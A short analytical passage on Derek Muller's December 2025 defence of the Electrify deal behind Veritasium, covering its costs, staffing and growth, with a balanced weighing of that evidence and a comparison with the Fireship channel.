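In a video on 24 December 2025, Muller replied that viewers could judge Electrify by what it had already done. He said that Veritasium's production costs had quadrupled since the deal and that more than 30 people now worked on it. The channel had made its three most-watched videos to date and gained 50% more subscribers. He also confirmed that he would appear less, and not at all in some videos, to spend more time with his family. Tubefilter's answer on AI and Shorts was an "unequivocal 'no'".

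The quadrupled costs are strong evidence against the charge of cost-cutting. The audience figures are weaker evidence, because a channel can grow while becoming worse, and Muller has a financial interest in defending the deal. Viewers also still have a fair complaint about disclosure, since they were right that something had changed and most of them had to wait more than two years for him to explain it.

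A similar change at Fireship would be harder to spot. Muller's absence was obvious because he used to appear on camera, but Delaney's videos consist of a voice over memes and clips, so someone else could write the script without viewers noticing. Fireship has gained subscribers more slowly since 2024, so Muller's growth figures cannot be assumed to apply to it, but the slowdown does not show that Electrify harmed the channel. Electrify says it has strengthened Fireship's team but does not give the number of people or the production budget.
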